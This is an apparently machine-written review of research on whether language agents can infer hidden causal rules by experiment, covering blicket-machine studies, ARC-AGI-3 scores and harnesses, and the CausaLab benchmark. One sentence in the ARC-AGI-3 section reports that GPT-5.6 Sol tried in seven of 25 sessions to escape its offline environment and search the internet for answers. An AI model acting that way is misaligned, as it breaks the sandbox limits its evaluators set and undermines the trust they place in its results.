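The gated versions did far better, but they did about as well without Qwen, so the language model contributed little. Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to the way the gate updates memory, but that may not fully explain it. The share of true links found also rose, from 43 to 61 percent, and a filter that only rejects candidates can't find more true ones, so the gated runs probably gathered better evidence as well.

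The false links to sensors don't show that Qwen itself confuses sensors with their targets. In a separate test, the researchers gave Qwen written records of experiments and asked yes-or-no questions about them. It accepted none of the synchronized sensors as direct targets. It judged ordinary mechanisms poorly, though, with a balanced accuracy of 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A simple rule that compared each action with a control accepted 94.4 percent of the sensors, and adding the gate cut this to 5.6 percent. These results are very informative about how to store evidence, but we can't infer much from them about how a stronger model would handle the same worlds.

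Few studies directly test agents whose actions disturb their own measurements. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) comes closer, but it studies a very small neural network rather than a language model. The network's action shifted one of its four inputs, and its only task was to predict what came next. When the researcher disconnected the action for 2,000 steps, the network recovered to 74.8 percent of its earlier accuracy. A comparison network, whose input had been shifted by random noise with similar statistics, recovered to 57.2 percent. The difference is consistent with the first network having learned which changes it caused, but that network never had to infer a rule from measurements it had disturbed.

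### Choosing which cases to see

An agent can also mislead itself even when every reading is correct and its actions disturb nothing. Suppose it has many buttons, each of which lights a lamp half the time, and it presses each button until the first failure before moving on. About half of the buttons fail on the first press and get a success rate of zero. If the agent averages the buttons' individual success rates, it gets about 31 percent, although the true rate is 50 percent.

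The bias comes from the agent's rule for when to stop pressing a button. The agent keeps pressing a button that does well early by chance, so it usually sees the success rate fall, but it abandons a button that starts badly and never sees the rate rise. Pooling all the presses would give a figure close to 50 percent, but only because the buttons are identical. If they differ, the agent has to go back to some of the buttons it abandoned.

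The slot-machine run in which the model pulled a wrong arm 19 times combines this problem with self-delusion. The model's own pulls made that arm look better, so it kept pulling it. It never once tried the best arm, and so it never saw the evidence that would have corrected it. This is selection bias of the agent's own making. (CausalGame tests selection bias with agents that see only survivors.)

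An agent can observe some effects only if it sets up the right conditions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an action that works, say, 30 percent of the time, either by chance or because it needs a hidden switch that is on in 30 percent of trials. An agent can't tell which explanation is right just by watching the results, but it can if it finds a way to turn the switch on.

Setting up the conditions also saves time when they are rare. If the right condition arises by itself in 2 percent of trials, an agent needs 500 trials on average to see ten useful cases, but only 20 with a procedure that creates the condition half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' worlds, the gated program found 12.5 percent of the rules with hidden conditions after 80 steps and 62.5 percent after 160, without reporting any false ones. The gated agents that used Qwen to choose actions found 17 percent at best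 in their 100 steps, no more than the same planners found without it.

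## Can agents find a simple hidden rule by experiment?

The standard blicket machine avoids most of the difficulties described so far. Every reading is correct, the agent's moves don't disturb the light, and the agent can try any combination. If an agent gets the rule wrong, the cause must be its expectations, its choice of tests or its use of the results. In early 2025, language agents often failed when the machine needed two objects together, but the best models released later that year rarely failed.

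### Adults, children and conjunctive rules

Adults have trouble with conjunctive rules too. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues showed preschoolers and university students a machine that lit only when blocks A and C were on it together. They then introduced three new blocks, D, E and F. The machine stayed dark the three times D was on it alone and the one time E was. It lit for D and F together, for all three blocks, and for D and F again.

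Nobody put F on alone, so F might be enough by itself, or the machine might need both D and F. The new results fit both explanations, so a learner can choose between them only by remembering that the machine needed two blocks before. Among those who had seen that earlier evidence, 92 percent of the children called D a blicket, compared with 25 percent of the adults. When the researchers asked how to turn the machine on, 21 of 25 children chose several blocks, while 18 of 28 adults chose just one. The adults therefore had a different belief about how the machine worked, not just a stricter idea of what "blicket" means.

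Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) tested the ages in between in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*. The share who called D a blicket was 56 percent at ages 6 to 7, 60 percent at 9 to 11, and 28 percent at 12 to 14. According to *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, both children and adults at first thought a conjunctive rule less likely, but the children changed their minds more readily. Gopnik and colleagues suggest this is because children have less experience and so hold weaker expectations, and perhaps also because they search more widely among hypotheses, regardless of how much they know.

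### Language agents at the machine

Early language models did badly even on written versions of these tasks. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested Google's LaMDA on a range of experiments from child psychology, and the model's lowest scores were on causal reasoning.

GX-Chen and colleagues had agents run the experiments themselves in a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets, and a limit of 32 moves. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from 2024, and the versions of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 available in March 2025. The researchers told the agents that the machine followed "some hidden rule" but did not list the possible rules.

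The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and generally worse on conjunctive machines than on disjunctive ones. For comparison, the researchers wrote an "oracle" program that always picks the move likely to reveal the most, and it always found the blickets. The table below converts the eight-object results into the average number of hypotheses, out of 512, that still fit the evidence when exploration ended.

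| Explorer | Disjunctive machine | Conjunctive machine |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 65 |
| Random moves | 30 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97 | 104 |

On the conjunctive machine, R1 did no better than a program making random moves, even though R1 is a reasoning model. The random program had an advantage because it always used all 32 moves, while the agents could stop early. GPT-4o usually stopped after about 19.

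More reasoning did not help either. GX-Chen and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, and found that the models explored conjunctive machines less efficiently at higher settings. The researchers suggest that extra reasoning may strengthen a model's existing preference for disjunctive rules, but they did not test this.

### Are conjunctive rules harder to find?

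Conjunctive rules are no harder for a learner that chooses its tests well. With eight objects, the oracle needed 12.7 moves on average for conjunctive machines and 14.6 for disjunctive ones.

The two rules are mirror images. Suppose there are four objects, two of them blickets, and the learner starts with all 32 hypotheses. It tests each object alone. On a disjunctive machine, two objects light it and two don't, which leaves one hypothesis. On a conjunctive machine, no object lights it, which leaves twelve hypotheses. The machine may never light, or it may need all the objects in any one of the eleven possible groups of two or more. If the learner instead tests all the objects but one, leaving out a different object each time, the four tests leave one hypothesis for the conjunctive machine and twelve for the disjunctive one.

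A habit of testing single objects can therefore make a learner look biased even if it has no preference between the rules. GX-Chen and colleagues also found that, in a three-object version, agents generally explored less on disjunctive machines than on conjunctive ones. They took this as a sign of bias because children explore both kinds equally. But even an unbiased agent has good reason to stop sooner on a disjunctive machine if it tests objects one at a time.

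In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, children took nearly the same average number of actions on conjunctive machines (12.45) as on disjunctive ones (12.39), but these averages combine two groups with opposite patterns. Children who had seen examples that revealed the possible rules took more actions on the disjunctive machine than on the conjunctive one (15.4 against 12.7), while those who had not took fewer (9.0 against 12.2).

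### Poor tests or poor use of results?

To separate poor testing from poor reasoning, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models records of finished experiments and asked only for the conclusions. On conjunctive machines, every model did better with the oracle's record than with one made by GPT-4o, so poor tests were part of the problem. But only R1 came close to a perfect score with the oracle's record. GPT-4o still did worse on conjunctive machines than on disjunctive ones, although both records contained enough evidence to settle the answer. R1's trouble was therefore mainly in choosing tests, while GPT-4o also had trouble using good evidence.

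The published transcripts include an example of each problem. In one, the machine needed both objects 2 and 5 to light. GPT-4o incorrectly wrote that object 2 had lit the machine alone, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket. In the other, the machine needed both objects 5 and 7. In the record, objects went on the machine one by one until object 7 lit it, then object 7 came off and went back on. R1 concluded that object 5 was not a blicket and that object 7 was probably enough. Nothing in the record contradicted this, but nobody had tested object 7 alone.

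The researchers also gave the models a text version of Lucas and colleagues' experiment, in which the learner doesn't choose any tests. Much like adults, most models leaned toward the disjunctive answer even after seeing that the machine needed two objects. Poor test choice can't explain this result. The models either had a strong prior preference for disjunctive rules or failed to apply what they had just seen to the new objects.

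GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that models picked up this disjunctive bias from text written by adults. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on judgments about an effect with two possible causes, and most of the models did not make the typical human errors. Those errors differ from the disjunctive bias, but the result gives some reason for caution about this explanation because it shows that models don't inherit every human habit of causal reasoning.

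### Making the agent list its hypotheses

To remedy this, GX-Chen and colleagues made the agent consider many rules at once. The model writes a list of different hypotheses, each as a short computer program that predicts whether the light will be on. The harness runs every program against the record and deletes those that get any reading wrong. It then gives the model the remaining hypotheses, and the model picks a move that could disprove some of them. If none remain, the model writes a new list.

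The researchers tried starting lists of 16, 32, 64 and 96 hypotheses on the eight-object machine. Longer lists led to better exploration and more correct answers, and the gap between the two kinds of rule disappeared.

This doesn't show which weakness caused the original failures, because the method addresses all of them. The list weakens the model's preference for disjunctive rules, the instructions require tests that could disprove a hypothesis, and ordinary code checks the hypotheses against the results. The prompt also limits the model to machines that need one blicket or all of them, a restriction the ordinary agent never learned.

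The method may also work less well when there are many more possible rules. With eight objects, only 64 rules involve one or two blickets, so the longer lists could include all of them. In a less restricted world, the list might never include the true rule.

Training can help too. *Failing to Falsify* reports that models fine-tuned to seek counterexamples in a number game also did better on a blicket test.

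### Does choosing the tests help?

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* replaced the word "blicket" with "nexiom" so that participants would be less likely to rely on what they knew of earlier studies. The task used four objects. One group of 102 adults chose their own tests, a second group of 102 watched them, and a third group of 102 proposed tests but received the results of a paired participant's tests instead. Afterward, everyone said which objects were nexioms and chose between the two kinds of rule, which the instructions had not named until then.

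On conjunctive machines, 69 percent of the people who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who watched. The people who chose their tests also picked the right rule more often (82 percent against 69 percent). Both groups had the same evidence, so those who chose their tests used it better. They knew what each test was meant to find out, which may have made the results easier to interpret.

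The group that only proposed tests did worst, with 12 percent identifying the right objects and 57 percent the right rule. The study concludes that people need to see the results of the tests they chose. This group's results are hard to interpret, though, because anyone who mistook a result for the outcome of their own proposed test would have learned from false evidence.

The study attributes adults' earlier failures to passive learning, but adults probably improved partly because they had better evidence. Lucas and colleagues deliberately left out the test that would have shown whether D was a blicket. In the nexiom task, people could run any test they needed, and those who watched could benefit too.

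The models also chose their own tests. The table below shows how often they and the first group of adults got both the objects and the rule right.

| | Conjunctive | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
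| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Every model did worse on conjunctive machines, but for GPT-5, released in 2025, the gap was only two trials. GPT-5 also beat the average adult on both kinds of machine. In the conjunctive trials it solved, it averaged 10.4 tests, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. The study says that even strong models generally remain below "top" humans on conjunctive rules. However, it selected those six people because they had answered perfectly, so no model could have scored higher. The model results are also less certain than 24 trials would suggest, because each set of 24 is six arrangements repeated four times, at a setting that makes a model's answers vary very little.

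Stopping too soon may explain many of the human failures. Adults averaged 9.6 tests on conjunctive machines, and those who succeeded averaged 11.2, which implies that those who failed averaged only about six. Someone who starts by testing each of the four objects alone still has twelve hypotheses left, and stopping after six tests leaves only two tests to narrow them down.

The study also concludes that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests. Its experiments can't establish this, because no model took part in the watching condition. The nearest evidence comes from GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that older models did better on conjunctive machines with the record of the oracle, a program that chooses good tests, than with GPT-4o's record. A direct test would be to give one copy of a model the record that another copy had produced, and check whether the copy that chose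 the tests did better.

### Newer models and harder experiments

Alderete and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, on the standard machine and required it to name both the rule and the exact set of blickets. It was right in every run on both kinds of machine, with or without the harnesses they had built. But their instructions described the two possible rules, and GX-Chen and colleagues' did not. The perfect score could be due to the better model, the extra information or both.

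In the version where the rule changes partway through, the machine needed two objects until it had lit three times, then switched to a disjunctive rule. Sonnet 4.5 without a special harness gave the right final answer in 96 of 110 runs. In 12 of the 14 failures, it identified the old rule correctly but answered after the third success, before it had seen any reading under the new rule or had any reason to expect a change.

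The newest models in these blicket studies date from 2025. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tests thirteen models on a harder task, in which an agent has a limited budget for observations and interventions and must find the direct causes of an outcome. Across 3,802 runs, almost every failure came from inadequate evidence. Agents ran experiments that could not isolate an effect, left some possible causes untested, or collected too little data. They seldom failed to resolve conflicting evidence. With a bigger budget and better tools, they tested more of the possible causes but still did not hold the others fixed while testing one.

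The blicket games of GX-Chen and Alderete can't reveal that weakness. Each move changes only one object, so any two consecutive readings form a controlled comparison even if the agent didn't plan one.

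## Can agents learn the rules of an unfamiliar visual world?

The blicket games specify which objects the agent can move and which light to watch. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games from March 2026, provides much less information. The agent gets a colored grid and a list of legal actions, and has to work out what the shapes are, what each action does and how to win. At launch, every leading model scored below 1 percent. By November 2026 the best model scored 100 percent, but it scores about 70 percent with a harness that keeps less of its earlier reasoning.

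### How a game works

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid whose cells each have one of 16 colors. Depending on the game, the agent can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move, or select a cell by its coordinates. After each move it gets a new grid, or a short sequence of grids if something travels across the screen. The designers left out words, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and characters that pursue goals.

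Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels add mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. In the game ls20, described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), the player moves through a maze, and stepping on a switch changes an icon on a distant part of the screen. The player gets no hint that the switch matters or what the icon is for.

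Random play wins the first level of ls20 about once in 355 tries, and the foundation's general limit for a level was one in 10,000. Systematic search does better. The winning program in a 2025 preview competition was a small network that learned which actions change the picture and concentrated on those. It scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games, mostly by trial and error.

The final benchmark has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models over the internet, and the fully private set for a competition in which programs run offline. It deliberately made the public games easier, and the hidden games mostly use different mechanics, so an agent's score on the public set is weak evidence of how it would score on the hidden ones.

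### What the score measures

The score compares the agent's number of moves with that of people playing for the first time. The agent's score for a level is (h / a)², where h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of moves. With a baseline of 10 moves, an agent that takes 20 gets 25 percent and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. An agent that takes fewer moves than the baseline can get up to 115 percent on a level, which can make up for lower scores elsewhere in the game.

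Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29 percent. An agent that finishes all six levels in twice as many moves as the baseline scores only 25 percent, even though it has probably learned more of the rules.

A score of 100 percent is also better than an average person would get. About ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranks only the people who completed it by their number of moves and uses the middle person's count as the baseline, or the higher count if two people are in the middle. For the game vc33, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten players, of whom six finished all seven levels and one finished none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3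 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

Agents can think and run code without using moves, but every experiment uses at least one. Suppose the baseline is 20 moves and an agent could win in 20 by acting on its first guess. If it uses five more moves to check that guess, its score falls to 64 percent. An agent that guesses correctly and doesn't check therefore scores higher than one that investigates carefully, so a high score doesn't show that an agent tested its conclusions. However, the models have no particular reason to skip checks to raise their scores, because OpenAI notes that they are not told how the test scores them.

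### Scores on the hidden games

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best score at launch was 0.51 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The scores below are all for the semi-private games.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | |
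| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

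ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model, including the 100 percent for GPT-6.2 and the 97.72 percent for Fable 5.2. The standard-harness scores in the last three rows come from ARC Prize's December 4 results, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but lower with the adapter.

Some of the models wrote down rules as they played. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and needed fewer moves than the median tested person on 96 percent of levels.

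The newer models may have practiced on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 on one of them, the model used the benchmark's number-to-color code, although the prompt never mentioned it. Similar practice could make ARC-AGI-3 less of a test of unfamiliar worlds, but an agent would still have to find the rules of a hidden game by playing.

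Progress in the offline competition is also hard to attribute to leaked games. Entrants must use open models and have one graphics processor and nine hours for the whole set. Banwait reports that the leading entry at the end of June, by Tufa Labs, scored 1.21. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56 percent.

### What changed besides the model

After GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, OpenAI looked at how the official harness handled its memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid takes at least 4,096 characters, one per cell, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids. The human baseline for one level of vc33 is about 50 moves, so an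 agent could lose its early experiments before it finished the level.

OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thoughts in the conversation, and compaction summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives figures only for both settings together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both kinds of harness.

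GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit OpenAI's explanation. On the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. With the provider adapter, it scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent at every level from medium up. Extra thinking before each move seems to help mainly when the model has to reconstruct what it has already worked out.

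This complicates the earlier suggestion that a harness might keep an agent's readings and drop its conclusions. Sinha and colleagues found that a record full of mistakes made some models less accurate, but in their task the model could compute each answer directly from the words and numbers it had seen. In a hidden-rule game, the conclusions include hypotheses that took many moves to reach, and dropping them would lose that work.

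#### Writing the game as a program

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, makes the agent's hypotheses explicit. The model first decides what the grid contains, such as a red square that moves and a door that can be open or closed. It then writes a program that predicts how these things change after each action, and the harness compares the predictions with the record of past moves. If the program predicts that the red square will move right, but in the record it stayed where it was, the model revises the program, perhaps by treating the gray cells as walls. Once the program fits the record, the agent can use it to search for a winning sequence of actions and play that sequence in the real game. If the game then departs from the prediction, the agent revises the program again.

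This method suits the score because moves inside the program don't count toward it. It also resembles the approach of GX-Chen and colleagues, who had models write lists of short programs for the blicket machine. In ARC-AGI-3, however, the model also has to choose the variables, and a program can't express the true rule if the model never treated the distant icon as part of the game.

The table below gives scores on the 25 public games, so none of them belongs in a comparison with the semi-private scores above.

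| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% | |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | |
| Plain coding environment | 73.7% | 96.2% (Opus 5) |
| Schema | 95.35% | 98.98% (Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) |
| AVO | | 100% (Opus 5) |

Schema's scores include some second attempts. When Schema scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran that game with Fable 5, or with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, and kept the better result. OPINE-World, which also has agents write and test a program that models each game, had reached 78.4 percent by July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

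The plain coding environment came from a test by the developer Jeremy Berman, which the Chinese outlet 新智元 described in *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). Berman gave the model a place to run code, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened, but didn't tell it to write a model of the game. Opus 5 still wrote 269 programs. It wrote code to read the grid in all 25 games and search functions in 23, but a working simulator in only nine. It finished 24 games, so most of them can't have required a full simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol used about three times as many moves, and in seven of its 25 sessions it tried to escape its offline environment and look for answers on the internet.

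Public scores are weak evidence about unfamiliar games. The foundation has released a program that scores 100 percent on the public set by replaying human moves. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, reports the maximum score on the public set but warns that the model was released after the games. Some announcements also mix public and semi-private scores. NVIDIA (2026) says its agent system, AVO, raised Opus 5 from 30 to 100 percent, but 30 percent is the model's score on the semi-private games and 100 percent is AVO's on the public ones. The GPT-5.6 Sol column is a fairer guide to what a harness can do because the model and games stay the same, though the reasoning effort and number of attempts vary.

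### Errors of seeing and errors of inference

An agent can fail one of these games by misreading the picture, or by reading it correctly and drawing the wrong conclusion. Banwait argues that perception is the main problem. To show this, Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, the first level of ls20 in several forms.

| What the model had | Moves used |
|---|---|
| The grid as 4,096 numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
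| An image of the grid | 12 to 24 |
| An image and a description of its layout | 12 |
| The ability to write and run search programs as well | 6 |

People need about 10 moves. The first two rows differ greatly even though the rules were the same, so the model probably did have trouble reading shapes from a list of numbers. But Banwait ran only one trial, on an introductory level.

A second test used a harder level of the same game. With screenshots alone, the model used up all its moves on shapes that did nothing. When told what each shape was and how the mechanics worked, it won in six moves. Banwait concludes that the model could plan well and had failed only at perception. But the briefing included the rules the model was supposed to discover, so the test doesn't show whether the model failed to see the shapes correctly or failed to infer the rules. The same problem affects Banwait's estimate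 that "perceptual misinduction" caused 72 percent of the lost score in games where the agent stalled. The term covers wrong beliefs about what an object is, but also about what it does, which is part of the hidden rule.

Banwait's own software separates the two more cleanly. It uses ordinary code to read the grid, find the objects and compute facts such as which areas connect. On 23 games not used in its design, it reproduced every cell correctly. It also guessed each object's role from a single picture, such as which one the player controls, but was right only 6 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the kind of guess. An agent can therefore see the whole screen correctly without knowing what the objects do. The software gives the model the geometry as fact and each role as a guess, along with one move that would test it. The complete agent scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games,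 up from at most 0.27 for an early version, but Banwait had also changed how the agent acted and stored its history.

The ARC Prize Foundation takes the opposite view, that perception is not what limits leading models. It cites Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0 percent on a version of the game tr87 by itself and 97.1 percent with a harness from Duke University. That harness lets the model run code on its past grids, so the code may have handled some of the perception. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0 percent with and without the harness, and the scores alone don't show whether it misread the grid or misunderstood the game.

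Later results better support the foundation's view, at least for the strongest models. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the provider adapter. According to ARC Prize, the two harnesses differ in how they preserve the model's earlier work, and that difference would not help much if the model couldn't read the grid. Poor vision therefore can't explain most of the points Astra lost on the standard harness. It may still hold back smaller models, such as the one in Banwait's agent.

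*GameReplica* (2026) tests rule learning from images more directly. An agent plays a web game that it can see only as pixels, then writes a copy of it, and the benchmark scores the copy's appearance and rules separately. Agents reproduced the appearance better than the mechanics, which suggests that they often saw a game well enough but didn't work out how it behaved. The weaker models mostly failed earlier, while exploring. But writing a working copy also takes programming skill, so some errors in the mechanics may be coding bugs rather than wrong beliefs about the game.

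### What the games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent clean evidence. Every grid is an accurate picture of the screen, and the world changes only when the agent makes a move. The ARC Prize Foundation replays recordings of wins and losses to confirm that the same moves lead to the same results. An agent can therefore check a result by undoing the move or restarting the level, then repeating the move once.

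The games are only partly visible, though. When the foundation maps out a game, it identifies each situation by the picture and some hidden state, so the same move can have different effects in two situations that look identical. An agent may have to remember what happened several moves ago to predict what the next move will do. The evidence is partial in this sense, and the high scores show that the best agents can cope with at least some hidden variables.

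Self-interference hardly arises, because the agent's moves change the game without distorting the agent's view of it. A warm probe, by contrast, changes the temperature of the water sample it measures. If an object moves every turn whatever the agent does, the movement could look like an effect of the agent's action. The agent can check by returning to the same position and making a different move. It can still mislead itself by choosing which cases to see. For example, if it never steps on the switch in ls20, it won't learn what the switch does.

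The agent chooses every action in these games, so they have no hidden confounders of the kind in the earlier example, which arise only when someone or something else chooses the action. The games also don't give the agent a biased sample of past results to learn from.

Without noise, a single wrong prediction is enough to reject a program, which makes a harness like Schema much more powerful. But if each grid had a 1 in 20 chance of containing an error, the true program would have only about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95^100) of matching every grid over 100 moves. A harness that required a perfect match would almost always reject it. The model might then add special cases to explain the errors, and end up with a program that fits the whole record but makes worse predictions than the true one. A harness that allowed a few mismatches would keep the true program, but also false ones that go wrong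 only in rare situations.

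## Does a correct prediction show that the agent found the mechanism?

An agent can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game without stating its rules. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents for both a prediction and the mechanism behind it, and scored the two separately. In one setting, the best agent predicted correctly 92 percent of the time but stated fewer than a third of the causal links. However, it stated almost no false links, and it didn't need the links it left out to make its predictions.

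### An episode in CausaLab

The agent works in a simulated laboratory with crystals from an imaginary planet. Each crystal has properties such as temperature and radiation, and a resonance frequency that depends on some of them. The software draws a new structural causal model at random for each episode, so the agent can't rely on anything it has read about real crystals. All the crystals in an episode follow the same model but have different property values.

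The agent first gets records of earlier measurements, two in the standard version. It then experiments on one crystal, changing one property at a time and reading the results. It can do this up to 12 times when there are four variables, including the frequency, and up to 20 times when there are six. Finally, it sees the properties of a second crystal, which it can't experiment on, and has to predict that crystal's frequency. At every step it also writes down its current hypothesis as a list of causal links and an equation for the frequency.

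Suppose radiation raises temperature, and temperature raises frequency:

temperature = base + 2 × radiation

frequency = 50 + 3 × temperature

Interventions in CausaLab shift a property, but its causes still affect it. Suppose each unit of radiation adds 2 to the temperature. If radiation is 5 and the agent sets temperature to 10, the software changes only the base, so the temperature becomes 10 + 2 × 5 = 20. An intervention that overrode this equation would hold the temperature at 10 regardless of radiation. Yang and colleagues chose shifts to imitate a laboratory control that adjusts a baseline, much as a heater warms a room that the sun also heats.

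Shifts still reveal causes, because they affect only the shifted property and the properties downstream of it. Raising radiation by 1 raises temperature by 2 and frequency by 6. Raising the temperature's base by 1 raises frequency by 3 and leaves radiation unchanged. Temperature therefore accounts for the whole effect of radiation on frequency (2 × 3 = 6), so radiation has no direct link to frequency. In a linear system without hidden disturbances, one shift per property is enough to find every link, provided the agent can shift them all. The standard budget allows four shifts per property.

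The researchers compare the agent's links with the true ones. Precision is the share of stated links that are true, and recall is the share of true links that the agent stated. Edge F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that states only the link from temperature to frequency, one of the two true links, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. If it adds a backward link from temperature to radiation, its F1 falls to 0.5.

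With either graph, the agent can predict the frequency perfectly. For a crystal with a temperature of 20, it answers 110, because its frequency equation is right and it can read the temperature directly. It would go wrong only if asked what happens when radiation rises by 10. The frequency would rise by 60, but the agent would predict no change because neither graph has a path from radiation to frequency.

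### Right predictions from incomplete graphs

The main result closely resembles this example. The table shows average scores on six-variable graphs for GPT-5.2-high, a late-2025 OpenAI model run with high reasoning effort.

| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | Edge F1 | F1 for direct causes of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
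| 5 records, up to 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Up to 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The agent's graph in the first row was incomplete rather than wrong, although the project page, *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery*, describes the row as "The right number, the wrong graph." A precision of 1.00 means that every link the agent reported was true. The agent found the direct causes of frequency, with the right coefficients, but left out most of the links among the other properties.

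Records were enough for the frequency equation because the instructions already stated that the properties determine the frequency and that every relationship is linear, so the agent only had to fit an equation. The properties' base values vary from crystal to crystal, and records alone may not show which of two linked properties causes the other. The instructions also told agents that could not intervene to state explicitly what remained ambiguous, so leaving out the links between properties may have been the right response.

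The agent inferred a much better graph when it could intervene, but its predictions were no better. With five records and no interventions, its predictions were right 90 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when it could also intervene. Each setting had at most 50 graphs, so that difference could be due to chance.

The last row is harder to explain, since the agent usually predicted correctly but seldom stated the right causes of frequency. The mismatch was even larger on four-variable graphs. With up to three interventions and no records, the agent got every prediction right, but its F1 for the direct causes was only 0.32. It could hardly have predicted so well without something close to the right equation. Perhaps it worked out the answer in its private reasoning and didn't update its written hypothesis. Precision, recall and F1 were all about one third, as they would be if a third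 of its final hypotheses were perfect and the rest were blank. A low score for the stated mechanism therefore doesn't always mean that the agent failed to find it.

Prediction accuracy and graph recovery both fell as the graphs grew. In the standard version, GPT-5.2-high predicted every three-variable case correctly but only 64 percent of the seven-variable ones, and its edge F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.75. The ranking of weaker models depended on the measure. On seven variables, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5 predicted more cases correctly than GPT-5 mini (36 percent against 16) but had a lower edge F1 (0.39 against 0.52).

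### Changing the equations and the evidence

Yang and colleagues also changed one feature of the test at a time, using GPT-5 mini on four-variable graphs.

| Change | Correct predictions | Edge F1 | F1 for frequency coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Quadratic equations | 24% | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Hidden disturbance, not aimed at frequency | 40–54% | 0.61–0.70 | 0.39–0.57 |
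| Hidden disturbance that includes frequency | 26–40% | 0.63–0.67 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Frequency can affect other properties | 56% | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Supplied intervention records | 90% | 0.73 | 0.64 |

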